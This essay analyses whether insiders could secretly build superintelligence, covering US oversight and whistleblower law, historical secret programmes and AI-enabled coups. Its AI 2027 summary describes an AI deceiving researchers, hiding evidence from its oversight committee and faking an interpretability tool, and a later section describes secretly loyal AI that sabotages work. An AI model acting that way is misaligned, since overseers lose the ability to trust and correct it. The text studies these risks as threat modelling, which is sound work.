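Congress could stop a project that the president supports by refusing to fund it, banning it with enough votes to override a veto, or removing the president from office. Most members would first have to know about the project, and the duty to inform them depends heavily on which organization runs it.

| Where the project sits | Who in Congress must hear of it | Wait before it starts |
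|---|---|---|
| A company, with a few White House officials who know | Nobody in particular | None |
| A special access programme at the Pentagon | The defence committees, though the details may go to at most 12 members | 30 days |
| A special access programme at the nuclear weapons agency | The defence committees, or only their senior members if the agency's head grants a waiver | 30 days, unless the agency's head waives it |
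| A secret programme outside these and similar laws, even if the president ordered it | Four party leaders | 30 days |
| A covert action abroad | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders if the president restricts the notice | None |

Under federal law, the Pentagon may not start a special access programme until it has notified the congressional armed services and appropriations committees, along with their defence subcommittees, and waited 30 days. If the defence secretary decides that disclosing details of a report would harm national security, he can limit them to the chair and senior minority member of each of these six committees and subcommittees, at most twelve people. An editorial note in the U.S. Code lists the yearly reports on these programmes as having ended in 2021, but the Pentagon must still give notice before starting a new one.

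The National Nuclear Security Administration is the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Code, its head can waive the notice and the 30-day wait on national security grounds, but must then tell the same senior committee members. An AI project in the nuclear weapons laboratories could therefore begin without the wait required of the Pentagon.

Congress closed part of a larger gap in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* applies to secret programmes "established anywhere in the Federal Government", including those the president orders. The Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate party leaders must hear about such a programme 30 days before it starts, and the office that runs it may not spend money until it has briefed them. If a president wanted to run version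 C from the White House, this law would require him to tell two leaders of the opposing party.

The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities and significant activities that agencies are planning. If the NSA helped to guard an AI project, that help might be reportable. But each agency decides which of its own activities count, and it then has 14 days to report them. For especially sensitive matters, officials by custom brief only the chair and senior minority member of each committee, known as the Gang of Four. No statute mentions this practice. People who have studied the early Gang of Four briefings describe them as oral and often cursory.

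Covert action, meaning a secret attempt to influence conditions in another country, has stricter rules. Training an AI in Nevada would not qualify, but using it to disrupt China's data centres might. The president must approve the action in a written finding, which cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. In extraordinary circumstances he may show the finding only to the Gang of Eight, the four party leaders in Congress and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. After 180 days he must give the full committees access to it or explain why he won't. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, that deadline would come too late. The president might also assign such an attack to the armed forces, whose operations often fall outside the covert-action rules.

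Officials don't always agree on which rules apply. According to Secrecy News, a blog on government secrecy, a new intelligence director said in 2009 that the surveillance and detention programmes begun after September 2001 were not covert actions, and so should never have had restricted notice.

None of these laws clearly covers version B. A company that trains its own model with its own money is not running a government programme, even if the president knows about it and approves. A lawyer might argue that the president's encouragement amounts to setting one up, but White House lawyers would be the first to decide whether it does.

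Members of Congress who are briefed have no veto. They can object to the president in private, ask for changes, or try to cut funding in the next budget, though that does little to a project that a company pays for. They usually can't consult colleagues or outside experts, and they may not know what to ask in a short oral briefing about a new AI system.

Still, even a briefing for four people could matter, because half of them belong to the opposing party and have something to gain by embarrassing the president. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. Only one member would need to disclose an AI project this way, but that member would have to be brave and very sure of the facts, since they could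 lose access to secrets and be accused of helping China.

### The oversight committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027* imagines in some detail what happens when a president joins the insiders. Kokotajlo helped write this thought experiment, so it isn't independent evidence for his argument. It is useful because it specifies who is involved and what they want, which the essay leaves vague.

In *AI 2027*, after the memo leaks, the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee. The committee has ten voting members, some of them company leaders and some government officials. The scenario's summary describes the officials as senior people from the Defense Department. The researchers who suspect Agent-4 of deceiving them can brief the committee but can't vote.

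The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that adds some safety training and monitoring but lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The officials want to stay ahead of China, whose leading project is two months behind. The White House also wants to keep OpenBrain from becoming too powerful and to calm an angry public. The people with the strongest reasons to worry about the AI have no vote, and everyone who does have one stands to lose a lot of power if the project slows down.

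In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own purposes. Agent-5 understands office politics better than any human, knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure the committee never sees it. It also builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test and reports that the thoughts are harmless. When China offers large concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees. By the end of 2027 the humans have probably lost any chance of controlling the AI. The AIs still ask the committee to approve major decisions, but it nearly always accepts their recommendations.

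In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. If the same ten people vote both times, only two have to change their minds. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the five next-largest AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. The rivals' leaders don't trust OpenBrain on safety, but they agree because they get a place in the project.

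The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, about half from the companies and the rest from government, including the president. Some of them daydream about taking over the world, and others fear that a colleague will do it. A few are held back by scruples, and the rest by fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AI would betray them. To protect themselves from each other, the members agree that the whole committee must approve any change to the AI's goals and that every member can read everything any other member asks it.

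The 2028 election is the first serious test of these rules, because the AI could be the best campaign adviser in history. The members support different candidates, and no one can get its help in secret. They decide to give both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might tell the press if they didn't. During the campaign, the vice president's opponent says that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he goes on to win the election.

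The story leaves open who keeps control. In one outcome, some committee members plot to hold on to power and others warn Congress. Because the committee is divided, the AIs don't all take the same side, and Congress can demand a share of control and perhaps pass it on to the public. In another, the ambitious members buy off or purge the rest and rule permanently, possibly behind manipulated elections. Some may do so because they fear a more open government would uncover their past crimes. By the story's estimate, the struggle would mostly be over by the end of 2028, before outsiders knew it had happened.

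No agency blocks the project in either ending of *AI 2027*. The Pentagon and the White House have seats on the committee that decides whether to continue, and the committee keeps that power even as Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. This fits Kokotajlo's argument, but he and his co-authors chose to write it that way. They considered the ending in which the committee votes to continue more plausible. *AI 2027* says in a note that the other ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

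The good outcome also requires that committee members distrust each other and that the records of what they ask the AI are genuine, and a real project might lack either. If one person controlled those records, or if the president appointed everyone on the committee, the rule about reading each other's requests would not protect anyone.

The scenario gives OpenBrain a clear lead over its American competitors. By the start of 2026 the real race looked closer, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two rivals only one month behind the leader. Several groups of insiders might then compete for the president's support. The first to reach him could ask for protection against the others, as OpenBrain does. But a president with three companies seeking his support would need any one of them much less, and each would have a reason to tell him what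 the other two were hiding.

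## What earlier secret programmes show

American presidents have backed several secret programmes that inquiries have documented well enough to show who knew, who objected and what the objections achieved. The Manhattan Project, the Iran-Contra operations and the surveillance the NSA began in 2001 all had presidential support, so they resemble versions B and C of a superintelligence project. The NSA's long dispute with civilian cryptographers is closer to version A, because the agency was trying to restrain people outside the government.

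### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and spent about $2 billion on the first atomic bombs. Some 125,000 people worked on it at its peak in 1944. Its director, General Leslie Groves, let workers know only what their jobs required, so most found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima.

Congress funded the Manhattan Project with almost no idea of its purpose. In 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told seven congressional leaders about the project because he needed their help to get the spending approved.

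Other members of Congress could see that an enormous project was under way. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated waste in the war effort, began asking about a huge site near Pasco, Washington, where the Army planned to make plutonium. In June 1943 Stimson telephoned Truman and told him, exaggerating, that only two or three people in the world knew about the project. Truman replied that he needed to hear no more. Patterson (1945) recalled in a departmental memo that the committee later decided to visit Pasco anyway, and that the War Department refused. He also wrote that members were growing restless about the project's size and cost, and about their failure to learn anything officially. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on a subcommittee for military spending, had demanded a visit a year earlier. In May 1945 the Army showed him and four colleagues round the uranium plants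 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

These members knew that the project existed but not what it could do. An official who knows where a company's data centres are, but not what runs on them, is in much the same position. Congress had more power over the Manhattan Project than any agency has over a private AI company, because it funded the project. Even so, with the country at war, Truman gave way after one call from an official he trusted. Most of the complaints in Patterson's memo were about waste. James Byrnes, who ran the office that coordinated the war economy, raised the same worry with President Roosevelt in March 1945, because the project had spent nearly $2 billion and still couldn't guarantee a bomb.

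Truman learned part of the secret anyway. In July 1943 he wrote to a friend that the plant would help to make a weapon with a terrific explosion. He did nothing with this knowledge. Truman became vice-president in January 1945, but Roosevelt didn't brief him. Stimson told him about the bomb on 12 April, just after Truman took the oath as president.

The people who objected to the bomb itself were mostly working on it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Groves held the petition back, and it did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the small committee that recommended how to use the bomb,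 then changed his mind and argued for warning Japan. None of them changed the plan or told the press about the bomb.

Soviet intelligence learned more about the bomb project than Congress did, as Kokotajlo points out. Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design without the project's security staff knowing. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* quotes an internal history from 1944 which claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial information from spies. The same history recorded more than 1,500 leaks, yet the public learned about the bomb only when Truman announced it on 6 August 1945. A project can leak a great deal without being exposed, because people who see only a fragment learn little from it.

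### Iran-Contra

Ronald Reagan's White House ran two secret operations in the mid-1980s. One armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The other sold weapons to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in the Middle East. Congress cut off all money for the contras' military operations in a law that Reagan signed on 12 October 1984. He then ordered his staff to find a way to keep the contras "body and soul together", according to the congressional report reproduced by The American Presidency Project. The National Security Council's staff, whose job was to advise the president, began running operations under Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North.

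Congress had used its power over spending, but the White House found the money elsewhere. Foreign governments and rich Americans gave some, and profits from the Iranian sales supplied more. Over $47 million passed through the accounts of North's private network, according to the *Executive Summary* of Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh's final report.

The officials who knew about the arms sales to Iran included the president, the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defence, and the director of the CIA. Only George Shultz at the State Department and Caspar Weinberger at the Defense Department argued against them. Weinberger told Reagan in 1985 that the shipments were illegal, and lawyers in his department agreed once they found out, but he eventually ordered the department to provide the weapons.

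Accounts differ on how much the objectors knew after that. The Los Angeles Times' *A Disdain for Government Seen as Cause of Problem* reports the congressional committees' 1987 finding that the White House had cut out the cabinet members who protested. The committees' majority report, excerpted in Brown University's *The Majority Report*, describes a small group of officials who saw other people's knowledge as a threat and kept information even from the secretary of state. But Walsh's investigators later obtained notes from 1985 and 1986, withheld by Weinberger and an assistant to Shultz, which showed that both secretaries had known much more than they told Congress. Walsh's account is more reliable because it rests on notes written at the time. It also gives less reason to rely on the agencies, since two cabinet members argued privately against a policy that one of them thought illegal,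 lost, and kept the secret.

The CIA also went along. Its director, William Casey, supported both operations, so his officers had to work with arms dealers they distrusted. Members of Congress suspected that North was helping the contras and asked Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, who denied it. McFarlane later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress.

Foreigners ended the secrecy. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying military supplies and captured an American who said he worked for the CIA. On 3 November a Lebanese publication reported the sales to Iran. Even then, two senior CIA officers lied to Congress to "keep the spotlight off the White House", as one of them put it. On 25 November Attorney General Edwin Meese revealed after an inquiry that some of the Iranian money had gone to the contras. The Office of the Independent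 Counsel considered his inquiry more an attempt to limit the damage than an effort to find the facts.

Few of those involved were punished severely. Walsh charged 14 people, according to the National Archives, and most pleaded guilty or lost at trial. An appeals court then overturned the convictions of North and of John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, because witnesses might have drawn on testimony the two had given Congress under a promise of immunity. The case against one CIA officer ended when the first Bush administration refused to declassify the evidence. Bush also pardoned six people, including Weinberger, whose trial was less than two weeks away. Los Angeles Times (1987) also reported that eight of the committees' 11 Republicans found the administration in "substantial compliance with the law". Officials deciding whether to break a law for a president's secret AI project would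 find this history reassuring.

### The surveillance programme of 2001 to 2007

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept certain international communications without a court order. The programme also collected records of calls and emails in bulk. It cost only about $146 million over five years, not counting staff.

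According to a draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, 3,033 people had been cleared for the programme by January 2007: 1,936 at the NSA, 467 at the FBI, 460 at the CIA, 64 at the Justice Department, 60 in Congress and 46 elsewhere.

Very few of the 3,033 could judge whether the programme was legal. Until May 2003, one lawyer, John Yoo, wrote all the Justice Department's opinions on it, and his supervisor wasn't cleared for the programme. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see the main opinion, the vice-president's lawyer refused, but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The agency's inspector general asked in December 2003, and the same lawyer refused again. The inspector general found it "strange that NSA was told to execute a secret program" of doubtful legality without seeing the legal theory behind it. Bush's order was kept in the NSA director's safe,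 and even the official who approved the interception targets couldn't read it. The inspector general's office called this secrecy a main cause of two early violations of the order.

The NSA carried out the programme anyway. Its director, Michael Hayden, always believed it was legal, and the agency's lawyers independently reached the same view. He and his successor briefed members of Congress or their staff 49 times, and Hayden said nobody ever told the NSA to stop. But in July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller raised concerns in a handwritten letter to the vice-president, saying he couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff or experts, which the secrecy rules prevented. He kept a sealed copy in case anyone later questioned what he had said.

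Most of the big telephone companies cooperated too. Three agreed within days, giving the NSA access to about 81 per cent of calls into and out of the country. Others refused or held back because their lawyers worried about liability. When one company's lawyer wanted outside legal advice, the NSA stopped seeking that company's cooperation because it didn't want another person to know.

Serious resistance began when different lawyers read the opinions. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2009) places the department's legal reassessment between May 2003 and May 2004. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office that had issued Yoo's opinions, concluded that the law did not support parts of the programme. In March 2004, while the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. Two White House officials went to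 the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme on 11 March without the department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and several colleagues were ready to follow them.

Bush backed down when he learned of this. He wrote in his memoirs that he had thought of the resignations that damaged Nixon in October 1973. On 26 March he ended the bulk collection of internet records and changed some other parts of the programme. The lawyers had achieved more than any other objectors inside the three presidential programmes. But they wanted a sound legal basis for the surveillance, and most of it never stopped. In July 2004 a judge of the secret surveillance court approved the bulk collection of internet records under a different law.

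The *New York Times* exposed the wiretapping on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed the report and defended the programme. By January 2007 the surveillance court had authorised the activities that remained, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of the wiretapping. Exposure therefore brought the surveillance under the oversight of judges and Congress but did not end it. The public got the fuller version of a 2009 report by five inspectors general only after the *Times* sued, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version*.

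### The NSA and civilian cryptographers

Until the 1970s the NSA had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. Then university researchers began to publish in the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The NSA wanted to limit the spread of this work because it could make foreign messages much harder to read.

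In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export rules. Hellman took legal advice and presented his group's work at a conference that autumn. In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida's university protested, both cases reached the newspapers, and the government withdrew both orders within about six months.

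The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group that included academics and the agency's general counsel recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice.

Export controls gave the agency more power, because software companies wanted to sell abroad. For much of the 1990s they could easily export only products with short, 40-bit keys. A graduate student broke one such key in three and a half hours in January 1997. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating Philip Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread overseas through the internet, and gave up in 1996 without charging him. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules violated the free speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The court later agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling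 never became final. By then the software industry and many members of Congress also wanted looser controls, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of them.

The NSA delayed strong encryption for years but did not stop it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had not given up entirely and had been secretly weakening commercial encryption.

A similar delay would matter far more to a company that needed only a few months to reach superintelligence. But the NSA knew whom to target because the researchers published papers and applied for patents, and it wanted them to keep quiet, which the insiders in a small-group project would already be doing.

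### The four cases compared

| Case | Who knew | Who was outside the secret | Who objected | What the objection achieved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 workers at the peak, few of whom knew the purpose | Most of Congress; the vice-president | Truman's committee; some scientists; a navy official | Tours for a few members of Congress; no change of plan | The president announced it in August 1945 |
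| Iran-Contra | A few White House staff and their network; at least seven top officials knew of the Iranian sales | Congress | Shultz and Weinberger | Very little | Foreigners exposed it in October and November 1986 |
| NSA surveillance | 3,033 people by January 2007 | Most of Congress; nearly all government lawyers | Justice Department lawyers | Changes to parts of it, one of which lasted under four months | A newspaper exposed it in 2005; courts and Congress then authorised much of it |
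| Civilian cryptography | Anyone who read the research | Nobody | The NSA | Secrecy orders for some months; export limits until 2000 | The government dropped most of the limits |

In these cases, agencies resisted outsiders more readily than programmes that the president wanted. The NSA fought civilian cryptographers for more than twenty years, but carried out Bush's surveillance programme within days of his order, without seeing the legal opinion behind it. It had practical reasons to treat them differently, since open cryptography threatened its ability to read foreign messages, while the surveillance programme gave it more to read. An agency might similarly fight a secret AI company if, for example, the company's system could break into the agency's networks. It would have much less reason to object if the president offered it that system to use against foreign targets.

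Resistance to the presidential programmes came slowly, and mainly from lawyers, leakers, Congress and foreigners. The Justice Department's lawyers confronted Bush 29 months after the surveillance began, and the *New York Times* published its story after 50 months. The secret aid to the contras continued for almost two years after the ban. The Manhattan Project ran for three years without public exposure. On the four-month timetable of *AI 2027*, opponents this slow would act too late unless they had started well before the research was automated.

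Bush's retreat in 2004 is the best evidence that people inside the government can overrule a president's wishes quickly. It took about two weeks and required senior officials who had read the documents, could point to a law, and would have made news by resigning. In version B, the White House could avoid putting officials in that position by never asking the Justice Department to approve anything.

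### Missing cases and smaller teams

Four cases that historians know well are not a fair sample. They leave out programmes that nobody exposed, so they probably make secrets look harder to keep than they are. For example, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. GCHQ kept this work secret until it chose to reveal it in 1997.

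Plans that an agency quietly stopped are also likely to be missing, which would make agencies look more obedient than they are. In July 1970 Nixon approved a plan for burglaries, mail opening and wiretaps against domestic radicals. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, objected, and Nixon withdrew his approval within about two weeks. This case counts against the pattern in the table, though Hoover had run the FBI for 46 years and few agency heads since have been as independent. Agencies were already using some of the plan's methods, and they continued to do so without Nixon's approval.

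The largest difference between these programmes and a future AI project is the number of people involved. The surveillance programme allows a crude estimate of how much this matters. More than 500 people had clearance by June 2002 and about 3,000 by January 2007. If an average of 1,500 people knew about the programme during the 50 months before the newspaper story, they kept the secret for about 6,250 person-years before one public exposure. Thirty people keeping a secret for six months would add up to only 15 person-years. At the same rate, the chance that one of them exposes the project in that time is about a quarter of 1 per cent.

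One leak is very weak evidence for estimating how often people leak, and AI researchers might talk much more readily. Most people in the surveillance programme saw only a small part of it and believed that they were preventing terrorist attacks. Thirty people building superintelligence would understand nearly all of what they were doing, and some might think it could kill everyone they knew. But even if each of them were a hundred times as likely to talk as someone in the surveillance programme, the chance of exposure within six months would be only about 21 per cent.

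## Checks inside the project

If no agency steps in, the insiders' colleagues may be the only people who can restrain them. They could refuse to do the work, argue against it or tell someone outside. The project might also have formal oversight, if someone set it up in time.

### Ten worried employees

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris describes ten worried employees at a careless company. They have little computing power or political support, so they can only take safety measures that need little of either. But the company runs like a start-up, and people who want something done can often just do it. Their measures can't make anybody else's job harder, he says, because colleagues would soon undo any that did. Even so, he believes that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger. He finds such a company "scarily plausible", either as the front-runner or as one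 of several careless rivals.

Some readers thought the scenario made the ten safety researchers too powerful. One reader put their share of the company's computing power at 0.3 per cent, not 3 per cent, because they made up 1 per cent of about a thousand researchers and the company would value their work less than other people's. That reader thought they could still do something useful. The bigger objection was that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing takes up somebody's time. A defender of the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need political skills that are rare among safety researchers.

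Even on Shlegeris's terms, the ten can't block the project themselves because they can't overrule anyone. He wants them to gather concrete evidence of danger that might persuade others to act, and one reader suggested adding anonymous leaks. Other readers warned that the company might forbid the research, keep it from being published, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

Worried employees also have to decide whether to stay. One reader counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. A public resignation can alert outsiders, but the person who resigns can't report what the company builds afterwards.

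### Open protest

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI workers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

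Signing took less courage than one might infer from these numbers. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so many engineers were agreeing with their bosses. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the statement did not ask for a slowdown at the time. Still, 267 signers, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous.

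Another letter is better evidence that staff will oppose their employers. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take on the work Anthropic had refused to do on the Pentagon's terms. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

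A single resignation can also get attention. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", left the industry in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly called him "correct". Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings, with some Republicans joining the Democrats who wanted new rules, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But the Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

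These protests suggest that a secret project staffed at random from the companies would include several worried people. They don't show whether those people would expose it, because the signers were discussing publicly known risks and didn't have to reveal a hidden system or classified information. The insiders also wouldn't choose their colleagues at random, and they could avoid the 867 people named on the July list.

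Google's censored search engine, Dragonfly, is a closer precedent. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it before the news site The Intercept exposed it in August 2018. Staff protested, and Google later abandoned the project. But work had been going on for more than a year before the leak. Google also needed to keep its engineers happy, which a mostly automated company would not need to do.

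### Whistleblower law for company staff

An employee who wants to warn somebody about a secret project may lose a lot of money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal yet.

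A small-group project could fall into the same gap, because building a very capable AI in secret may break no law. California's AI law partly closes the gap by protecting certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with the problem. But the law covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains the model but has no safety role may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

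A federal law on government contractors might protect her better. It covers contractors' employees who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress or to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. Several frontier developers have federal contracts, and a similar law covers defence contractors. But Congress did not write these laws with secret AI projects in mind, and they make exceptions for the intelligence agencies.

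The main proposal before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover AI companies directly. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it with bipartisan support, argues that non-disclosure agreements deter AI workers from going to the government (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, compare the bill of that name with existing whistleblower laws and find that it already does most of what they want. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. They could report to a suitable supervisor, the attorney general, a regulator or any member of Congress. A worker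 who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

A whistleblower would have to prove only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. That would help, because a company's motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it didn't dismiss her for her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation, and that other employees decide for themselves why it happened.

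The bill has gaps that the insiders could use. It protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so the insiders could cite almost any response, even a feeble one, to argue that a report isn't protected. It doesn't cover testers who work for an outside evaluation organisation, or stop a company from using a foreign employee's visa against her. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to also protect people who go public because the official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Without that protection, a whistleblower in version B would depend mainly on Congress, because the other official channels lead to the executive branch, and the president already supports the project.

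Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader draft from June, also has a section against retaliation.

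A whistleblower needs to reach someone who can act. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Representative Lori Trahan is now reworking the bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. The changes would make hiding automated research a breach that an employee could report. But the commerce secretary answers to the president, so the secretary's power to intervene would be far more useful in version A than in version B.

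### Whistleblowers with security clearances

The Espionage Act makes no public-interest exception for an employee who tells a reporter about a classified project, so she has to use official channels.

Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. An inspector general who finds the complaint credible sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later laws forbid agencies from punishing people who use these channels, including by taking away their clearances. But people who are punished anyway have to appeal mostly within the executive branch. An engineer without a clearance can't work on a classified project, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that outsiders generally shouldn't second-guess an agency's decision about who can have one.

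A complaint against a president has reached Congress before. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate a political rival. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence followed the Justice Department's advice and didn't send it to Congress. Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees obtained it in late September, about six weeks after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him, and he dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

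One officer therefore defeated an attempt to withhold information from Congress. But he relied on an inspector general who was willing to annoy the president, and his allegation was easy for members of Congress to understand. A complaint that an AI had secretly become good enough to replace its makers would need more explanation. Six weeks is also more than a third of the time between automated research and superintelligence in *AI 2027*. If the complaint went to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the next person to see it would be Jay Clayton, who also runs the Super Intelligence Force.

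A separate law covers civil servants outside the intelligence agencies, such as those at the Energy Department. In a government AI project, some of them would be safety testers who report dangers as part of their job. Under recent decisions, people whose job includes making such reports have to prove that the agency meant to retaliate, while other whistleblowers have to prove only that their report contributed to their punishment. Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden have proposed applying the easier test to both groups, according to Capitol Releases.

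### Why rulers need other people

Whistleblower laws help only while a project has staff. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when leaders no longer need human staff.

Even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them, officials have to carry out their orders, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a dictator can do. He has always needed some of them, though not all, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out. If AI systems did all these jobs and obeyed only him, he would no longer need anyone, including the allies who had helped him take power.

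Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors, the most visible of which is an AI workforce that openly obeys the people at the top. They imagine a company that trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system would then help with harmful but legal requests, possibly including making the next model secretly loyal to an executive. Similarly, a president could argue that military AI systems should put his orders first because he is commander-in-chief.

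Secret loyalty, another of the risk factors, means a system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Giving a major AI system a secret loyalty today would take a lot of technical work, and the people doing it would probably notice. Once AI does that work, a chief executive could order it without telling anyone, and each generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next. Even thorough testing by the armed forces before they buy a system might come too late, because an earlier model that never left the company had already passed on the hidden loyalty.

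The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people might have the only systems that far outperform human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while everyone else has weaker ones. The three risk factors can reinforce each other. For example, an openly obedient system can build a secretly loyal one, which can then do poor work for everyone except the person it is loyal to.

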